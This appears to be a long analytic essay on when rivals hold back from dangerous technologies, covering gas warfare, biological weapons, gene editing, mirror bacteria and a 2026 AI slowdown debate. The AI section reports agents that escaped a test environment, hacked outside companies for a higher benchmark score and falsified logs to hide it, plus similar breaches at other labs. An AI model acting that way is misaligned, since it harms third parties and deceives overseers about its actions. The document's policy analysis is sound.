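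Legro compares gas with two other kinds of warfare that governments had condemned between the wars and hoped to limit in 1939:

| Kind of warfare | Who favoured it | Incident | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships | Germany's submarine service | A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* against orders in September 1939 | By October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction |
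| Bombing of cities | Britain's air force | German aircraft bombed London by accident in August 1940 | Britain bombed Berlin |
| Poison gas | Neither side's armed forces | Polish mustard gas killed German soldiers in September 1939 | Germany did not reply |

All three limits came under pressure in the same war between the same enemies, and the two that failed were the ones an armed service on one side was eager to break.

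The two sides tried surprisingly hard to avoid a gas war. After the Polish incident, the German foreign ministry wanted to use it for propaganda, but General Franz Halder refused. In 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and had twelve soldiers with mustard gas wounds, but decided the evidence was too weak. When a German shell hit an Allied gas store at Anzio, in Italy, and a cloud drifted towards the German lines, the Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and his German counterpart believed him.

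British leaders behaved similarly. In 1940 the War Office ordered no publicity if Italy used gas in East Africa. In 1942 it had little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but feared that retaliating would bring gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence of Japanese gas use. Legro takes this as a sign that culture mattered more than calculation, although British cities were still within Germany's reach.

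In the models of conflict between suspicious rivals, a side that mistakes an accident for an attack can start a race that neither side wants. Here, though, commanders were so reluctant to recognize a gas attack that they treated even fairly good evidence of one as inconclusive. A shared preference for restraint can evidently make an agreement much more likely to survive mistakes.

It is less clear that this preference was moral, since officers who find a weapon awkward to use have a practical reason to avoid it, even without a taboo. Legro notes that both countries thought gas had significant military value, but their armed forces preferred to use the money and transport for other things. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany and told them it was absurd to bring morality into the question. They advised against the attacks for military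 reasons, and the air force did not want gas to displace its high explosive and incendiary bombs.

The American decision not to use gas against Japan is better evidence of a norm, but that norm was weakening. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) examines a 1945 proposal by General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, to use gas against the Japanese. Dolan argues that a taboo weakens when it conflicts with another norm that people hold. For a general, the obvious conflicting norm is the duty to save his own soldiers' lives. Japan surrendered that August, so nobody knows whether the taboo would have survived an invasion.

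### Breaking the rule and denying it

Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s. It didn't admit this until the last year of the war, and even then said it supported the general rule against gas. Price and Tannenwald contrast this with Germany's open defence of gas in 1915, and conclude that the taboo had grown stronger.

After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the Syrian government and the rebels each denied responsibility. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or not taboo* that these denials reinforced the norm against chemical weapons, as did Syria's decision to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty, in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use and provides for inspections. But Syria joined under threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine again in 2017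 and 2018. A government that denies using gas shows that it knows others condemn it, but a denial is easy to make and doesn't prevent further attacks.

The convention has done better at eliminating declared stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. By then its army had nuclear weapons and precise conventional ones, and had little use for gas.

### A treaty without inspectors

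President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. His government considered germs unpredictable in battle and already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could make. Restraint was therefore the best choice for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did.

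The two countries then helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, which they signed in April 1972. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and its preamble calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The convention put both the danger and a professed common value in a public text.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Britain had proposed on-site verification and a ban on research, but the American and Soviet text left both out. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

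The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed about a dozen of the scientists involved. The programme was the largest and most sophisticated of its kind that any country has run. Its scientists altered the surfaces of germs so that ordinary tests would not identify them. In a project called Hunter, they tried to hide viruses inside bacteria, so that antibiotics would kill the bacteria and release the viruses.

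Soviet planners seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Around the time of Nixon's decision, American intelligence fed the Soviet Union false hints of a secret US programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this a "horrendous mistake", because it may have strengthened the Soviets' existing belief that the United States had never stopped. The Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were making one.

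If that belief was sincere and decisive, the two countries were in a stag hunt, and the American lies destroyed the trust on which restraint depended. In that case, inspections could have saved the treaty. In December 1991 Ken Alibek, a senior official of the Soviet programme, visited former American weapons sites and found no sign of an active programme. By his own account, he had believed until then that the Americans were hiding one. He defected the next year.

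But fear of American cheating can't easily explain everything the Soviet Union did. A government that only wanted to match its rival had a reason to ask for inspections, which would have exposed any cheating by the rival. The Soviet Union resisted them, since they would have exposed its own work as well. It also built weapons more advanced than any the United States had made. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish what the programme was for or whom it was meant to target. The false belief that the United States was cheating may have been a motive, or an excuse for officials and scientists who wanted the programme anyway.

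Outsiders found the Soviet breach very hard to see because biological weapons plants look much like vaccine factories, from above and often from inside. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some leading American scientists found this plausible for years. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to handle the cover-up as Britain and the United States protested. Mikhail Gorbachev had admitted foreign monitors to a nuclear test site, but he was still hiding the biological weapons programme.

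Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, along with nuclear arms control, as an example of how recognising a grave common risk can lead adversaries to collective restraint. But the convention better supports their other point, that rivals need to verify each other's promises. The United States gave up biological weapons, which it thought it could do without, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme despite signing the same convention.

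The treaty still has some value. No government openly defends biological weapons, and very few have used them in war since Japan spread plague in China in the 1940s. But germs can infect the army that releases them, so even a government that didn't care about the treaty might hesitate to use them.

### Scientists who agreed to wait

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after Robert Pollack, another biologist, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

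In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in leading journals asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from tumour viruses to other DNA. The request had no legal force, yet nobody is known to have defied it.

About 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and voted to replace the seven-month moratorium with safety rules. The rules matched precautions to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, promoted the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the recommendations a condition of its grants.

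Work resumed so soon partly because the scientists had found a way to do most of it more safely, and partly because they were impatient. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but opposed further restrictions at Asilomar. Lawyers warned the participants that they could be liable for accidents, and many of them feared that politicians would impose stricter rules if scientists didn't write their own. That threat makes the rules weaker evidence of shared values.

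The danger of recombinant DNA research was common knowledge in that every molecular biologist had read about it and knew that others had, but nobody knew how large it was. As research continued without a disaster, NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s. The moratorium had sacrificed little to guard against a risk that proved smaller than its proponents had feared.

Holding back was easier because few laboratories had the necessary skills, their leaders knew one another, and most of the laboratories depended on the same public funders. Scientists could also gain credit for an experiment only by publishing it, which would have revealed any breach.

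That arrangement came under strain once a product was in sight. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing Harvard to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The NIH rules were voluntary for companies, and they did not cover the artificial DNA that Genentech, a new company, used to make human insulin in 1978.

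The pause also did nothing about secret military work. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up laboratories to make weapons with the same techniques.

### The scientist who did not wait

Gene editing raised a similar problem forty years later. CRISPR, a technique researchers developed in 2012, made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen place. If doctors used it on an embryo, the resulting child could pass the change to later generations.

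In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organisers stated that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing to start a pregnancy until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. They did not call for a ban, and they said laboratory research could continue. In 2017 a committee of the American academies was slightly more permissive, saying that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight.

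In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by copying a natural mutation, but tests showed that he had not reproduced it, and there were safer ways to protect them. He presented his work as consistent with the American committee's conditions, but almost everyone else thought he had ignored them.

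He Jiankui's colleagues had little doubt that his experiment was dangerous. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned it within a day or so, and the organisers of a second summit, then meeting in Hong Kong, called it irresponsible. But one person can break this kind of restraint. The medical benefit was small because parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by screening embryos, yet the prospect of being first made racing worthwhile for He even without a rival.

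Some scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy in an email months before the announcement. Mello replied that he disapproved and would rather not hear more, but he said nothing publicly. Several people knew privately of the breach, and any of them could have made it public, but none did so in time.

Chinese guidelines already forbade what He Jiankui had done but set no clear penalty. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two of CRISPR's pioneers, called for a global moratorium of fixed length, after which each country could decide for itself, but governments never adopted one. A third summit in 2023 said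 that editing heritable genes remained unacceptable for now.

Nobody has confirmed another gene-edited birth except that of a third child from He's own experiment, in 2019. Prison may have deterred others as much as condemnation did. The temptation to edit embryos also seems to be growing. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether this could be made safe.

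### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. No one has made one, but doing so was once a respectable goal. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, notes that the European Union, the United States and China have all funded work towards it, some as recently as 2019.

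In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might all fail to fight off a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics would probably not work, and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not infect it. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat, but the scientists thought a robust one might still spread widely.

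Several of the scientists who warned against mirror organisms had wanted to create them, but changed their minds while studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Because they were giving up an ambition, their warning was more credible than one from scientists who had never worked on the technology and had nothing to lose by condemning it.

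Institutions responded quickly for a danger that the scientists considered at least a decade away:

- In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that international guardrails should be in place well before anyone could make mirror life.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee joined many scientists in calling for a precautionary global moratorium.
- In July 2026 the US government classed creating mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal money may not support.

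The American rule has gaps. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lets agencies withhold grants for up to five years from scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden research, but it says that stopping privately funded work will require further legislation. It also leaves out most research done purely on computers, even if it designs new organisms. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous research of this kind. There is still no binding international prohibition.

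As of July 2026, no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism. Almost nobody would gain from having one. In the build-or-not model, if the harm from a disaster were a thousand times the benefit of making the first mirror bacterium, a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster would be enough to make restraint possible. Most laboratories would gain so little that they would hold back even if a rival did not.

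It is harder to decide whether to restrict the steps leading up to a mirror bacterium, because some of them are valuable. Mirror-image molecules break down slowly in the body, which makes them useful as drugs. Etelcalcetide, a medicine for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota assembled one that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Someone could eventually combine the two lines of work to build a mirror bacterium.

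The Straits Times reports no consensus on how early to stop research that could lead to mirror life. Scientists can easily agree not to build a mirror organism, but they disagree about whether to stop making its parts, which would require them to give something up. The number of people who could ignore such limits may also grow. The UN board warned that progress could make mirror life cheaper to create, and Dario Amodei has argued that powerful AI could greatly shorten the time needed.

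### Is restraint easiest where the prize is small?

The history of chemistry and biology seems to include many cases in which people recognised a danger and held back. A comparison of these cases suggests that their restraint depended at least as much on how little they gave up as on recognising the danger.

| Case | Was the danger widely known? | Did those involved share a rule against it? | What could one gain by breaking ranks? | Would others notice? | What happened |
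|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in 1915 | No | On paper | A way out of stalemate | At once | Restraint collapsed |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Partly | A brief advantage before retaliation | Usually | Restraint held in battle |
| Biological weapons after 1972 | Yes | On paper | Little for the United States, more for the Soviet Union | Rarely | Only the United States stopped |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, but not its size | Yes | A few months' lead | After publication | The pause held, then gave way to rules |
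| Editing embryos | Yes | Mostly | Fame for one scientist | After the birth | One known scientist broke ranks |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes, if the scientists are right | Yes | Very little | Uncertain | No known attempt |

Price and Tannenwald reject the old realist saying that governments ban only useless weapons in the case of gas, since military staffs often judged that gas would be useful. But it is harder to reject the weaker claim that governments and scientists find it easier to ban things they can replace or do without. If that is right, many successful bans will have covered things that mattered little to the people who gave them up.

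This can make open alarm look more effective than it is. Suppose there are 20 dangerous technologies, ten with small prizes and ten with large ones. People always hold back from the first ten and never from the others, whatever they know about the danger. Now suppose experts speak out about eight technologies with small prizes but only two with large ones, because they have less to lose by condemning something of little value. People will then hold back in eight of the ten cases where experts raised the alarm and in only two of the ten where they did not, even though the alarm had no effect.

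Hidden breaches also make restraint look more common than it was. In 1978 the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked like a success, because both superpowers appeared to be keeping their word. When nobody can check compliance with a treaty, states will tend to appear restrained until a defector or a factory leak exposes a breach.

The best evidence therefore comes from cases in which people gave up something they wanted. The recombinant DNA moratorium held back ambitious scientists at the most exciting moment in their field, though they gave up only seven months and expected to resume. The decision not to gas Japanese soldiers is another case, though Marshall was ready to reverse it. Legro's comparison also helps, because it looks at three kinds of warfare in the same war, between the same enemies. Governments had condemned all three, but only gas warfare, which no armed service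 much wanted, stayed within limits.

Berg concluded in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should seek agreement with the wider public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

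## Has open alarm about AI slowed the AI race?

Companies dominate AI research, but many of their own scientists and executives have raised the alarm. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote in the preamble that people could find it difficult to voice such concerns. They hoped to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared them.

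The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to TIME, their companies were widely seen as the three most advanced in the field. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed, as did scientists at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

From then on, each of the three company heads knew that the other two had publicly called AI an extinction risk, and that they knew the same about him. All three companies kept building more powerful models. They had not promised to slow down, and the statement doesn't mention doing so. Someone who wanted to reduce the risk could also believe that the best way was to win the race and build AI carefully. Common knowledge of these stated fears did not slow the companies, but the 2023 statement is a poor test of what would happen if they all called for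 restraint.

### An escape and a letter

The companies got more vivid evidence of danger in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. VOA cites a report that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training.

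A week later, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for an international slowdown, in case one became necessary. They acknowledged that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone.

Reports of how many people signed differ because the number kept growing. In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures. Nolan (2026) published *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* the next day, and by 2 August Willison (2026) had reported 1,324.

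In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an estimate from the first evening of how many of each company's staff had signed the letter. The estimate was based on employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
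| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are small, but the letter was only hours old, so they don't show that everyone else disagreed. Almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some employees at these companies still hide their worry, a form of preference falsification. An anonymous signature shows colleagues that somebody agrees with them, but not who they could count on. Mowshowitz also noticed that xAI's staff were missing.

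The letter was not a revolt against management. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Altman said that the company had helped shape its wording.

### The September calls

On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slower pace. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

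Rivals could still blame the attack on OpenAI's carelessness. Amodei called that a mistake and pointed to similar but milder incidents at other companies, including his own. He asked every leading developer to act as if the attack had happened to them. Anthropic has since reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta has disclosed an incident too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each disclosure makes it harder for a company to believe that only its rivals have the problem.

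Other AI leaders responded quickly. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post that Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reproduces. Musk said Amodei was right. Hassabis also agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
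2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that the evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, access badges and company laptops.

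A company that has evaluators can still race, but if it slows down, they may be able to confirm this to its rivals, which a social media post could not do. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of pacing, whether restraint lasts can depend on how soon a firm can detect a rival's secret progress.

### Did the companies slow down?

According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Altman cut back OpenAI's development in September. He wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure" could justify recklessness, which leaves open whether Chinese pressure could.

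On 29 September OpenAI introduced new products designed to make its AI more persistent and independent. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports this alongside other news from the same day. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity.

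Anthropic gave the most specific example of restraint on 30 November, when it said it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Six weeks is about a ninth of the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September to gain before AI became critically powerful.

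When Amodei announced the delay, he also proposed a law. It would require companies to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally, submit them to independent testing and admit evaluators. The government could block models it found unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

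A fixed wait would slow a fast race more than a slow one. A 90-day wait during which a company could not work on its next model would reduce its pace by a fifth if each generation otherwise took a year, and by half if each took three months. The proposal therefore targets the runaway self-improvement that Amodei fears most, and would affect ordinary progress much less.

It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from open alarm. OpenAI paused training because its own agents had broken out, and it might have done so without any letters or essays. Anthropic's delay fits its public calls better, but a company worried about its own model would have a reason to wait even if it had no rivals. A delay at one company also doesn't mean that the industry has slowed down, because others can use the time to catch up.

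### Would companies want a slowdown anyway?

A company can support common limits on AI without fearing it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms want common rules to relieve competitive pressure.

A simple example without any danger shows how this can happen. Suppose two companies share a market worth 10, and each can spend 3 to rush out its next product. If only one rushes, it gets 9 and its rival gets 1.

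| What the companies do | Profit of the first | Profit of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the first rushes | 6 | 1 |
| Both rush | 2 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both rush, but each would earn 3 more if a law stopped them both. Both might therefore support the law and say it was for safety.

Critics of the AI companies suspect them of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, often by keeping out competitors. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Audits and evaluators cost a rich company relatively little, and a limit on speed would help the leading company stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage" or America's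 lead.

Trump made nearly the opposite argument. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would ruin these companies, they have little selfish reason to ask for them, and their warnings are more credible. Sacks's charge makes sense only if the rules would leave the companies better off.

We can judge a company's motives partly by what it gives up while its rivals remain free to race. In the example, if only one company stopped rushing, its profit would fall from 2 to 1. Anthropic's six-week delay looks like a sacrifice of this kind. But Amodei says responsible behaviour can also help a company recruit. According to him, many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and when they tell the companies they turned down, as he asks them to, those companies become much more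 interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for recruits can spread good practices without any agreement, but it also makes adopting one weaker evidence of fear.

Resignations are harder to explain as a business strategy. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that humanity might not survive the transition to more powerful AI. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit in September and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Neither needed a law to protect the company's profits. Their departures are good evidence that some people who have worked at these companies believe the danger is real, but they don't show what the executives believe.

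The companies' motive matters for common knowledge because a government that suspects them of protecting their profits has little reason to accept their warnings as evidence. The motive might not matter if a law slowed everyone down anyway.

### Why don't the companies simply agree?

Rivals who want to hold back together need to tell each other so, but the antitrust problem Felstead warned about has already led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

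American courts don't usually treat similar behaviour by competitors as sufficient proof of an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need more evidence than the four endorsements. But even a weak lawsuit gives lawyers a reason to keep executives from saying "we will slow down if you will". That is the most useful thing a company in a stag hunt could say, but the more public and specific the offer is, the more it resembles an illegal agreement.

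Amodei has asked the government for antitrust waivers that would let companies coordinate on safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption, most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for legislation, even if it would restrict competition. Companies therefore have a legal reason, as well as a strategic one, to ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development instead of agreeing on a limit among themselves.

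### What Washington did

Trump rejected the call for a slowdown two days after Amodei made it, and said the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Members had already introduced several bills. Ted Lieu, a congressman who signed the 2023 statement, co-sponsored one that would require companies to be able to shut down their advanced systems. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

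Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also helped write a wider package of 11 AI bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of these had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped that the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and that the House could vote on a combined bill in December.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies agreed that developers of the most advanced models should have four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. They also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

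Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, and none of its four layers limits speed. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord's most useful feature for restraint may be the regular meetings, where all six companies can hear the same thing at the same time. Going by Chwe's model, that could be worth more than many private conversations. The companies would still have to be careful about antitrust law.

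### A hotline between rivals

Five days before the accord, Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "is always under human control". They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would meet by November. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

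Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first need to make their own companies report serious AI incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. An AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other would probably require notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

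The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, because a government whose hospitals were attacked by an American or Chinese AI might assume the attack was deliberate. It resembles the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, which helped them communicate but did not limit their arsenals. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries would allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

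Before the next summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

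Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi again asked for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for human control. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that neither the content of the guardrails nor a date for negotiating them was public. The article doesn't mention a separate session of the dialogue.

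In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The understanding extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is unclear what counts as a major operation, and an inspector would find it very hard to tell whether a human had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

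The leaders' agreement put no limit on how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said it would not affect their competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and China objected. Such restrictions may well slow Chinese AI, but China would not be choosing restraint.

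### Do American and Chinese leaders share the relevant values?

Both governments want to survive, and analysts told ABC News that an AI disaster on the scale some researchers fear would devastate both countries. That gives them a common interest in avoiding one even without shared values, since each can fear for its own citizens without caring about the other's. Shared values would have to add something to that interest, for example by making each side mind less if the other got ahead.

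There is little sign that open alarm about AI has slowed the race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. Amodei, who is more worried about the technology, still says authoritarian states must not build it first, and wants Washington to keep its export controls while seeking an agreement with China. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to accept second place. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, dismissed the call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

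Human control seems to be the best candidate for a common value, because the American and Chinese governments have both endorsed it repeatedly. But Xi presumably wants the Communist Party to keep control of AI in China, while American officials want their own government and companies to control the most powerful systems. If the leading AI could give one country power over the other, their agreement on human control resembles that between Francis I and Charles V, who both wanted Milan and fought wars over it.

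The military understanding avoids this difficulty because each side can keep humans in charge of its own forces without losing anything to the other. Generals usually want to keep humans in charge anyway. The promise would be stronger evidence of restraint if either country had kept it when a machine could fight much better alone. The same limitation applies to the weapons that governments found easiest to give up.

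The leaders' beliefs about the danger are also hard to judge. In little more than two months, Trump went from calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax to saying at a briefing that he worried AI might be too powerful. At the same briefing, he said he would keep pushing for more data centres. During those months, a series of technology outages alarmed the public, and voters turned against new data centres. Beijing can't easily tell whether Trump changed his mind or responded to public opinion, and either way he might change his position again.

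The clearest Chinese warning came in November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. When Malenkov gave a similar warning about nuclear war in 1954, his rivals in the Soviet leadership attacked it for contradicting party doctrine, whereas a Chinese official who is worried about AI can now quote the party's own journal.

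*Qiushi* is also written mainly for party members, so its warnings are probably less intended to reassure or influence foreigners than a summit speech would be. But the essay does not set policy, and American officials who think China wants to slow them down may still dismiss it. Some of VOA's experts hope the dialogue will let each government explain its estimate of the danger and the evidence behind it. If it does, the two estimates may move closer together, though Aumann's agreement theorem does not guarantee this if the governments distrust each other's reports.

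### What rivals still don't know about each other

Open alarm has made some of the conditions for restraint common knowledge, or close to it, but progress is uneven:

| Condition | The leading American companies | The US and Chinese governments |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have escaped their developers' control in tests | Common knowledge | Probably common knowledge |
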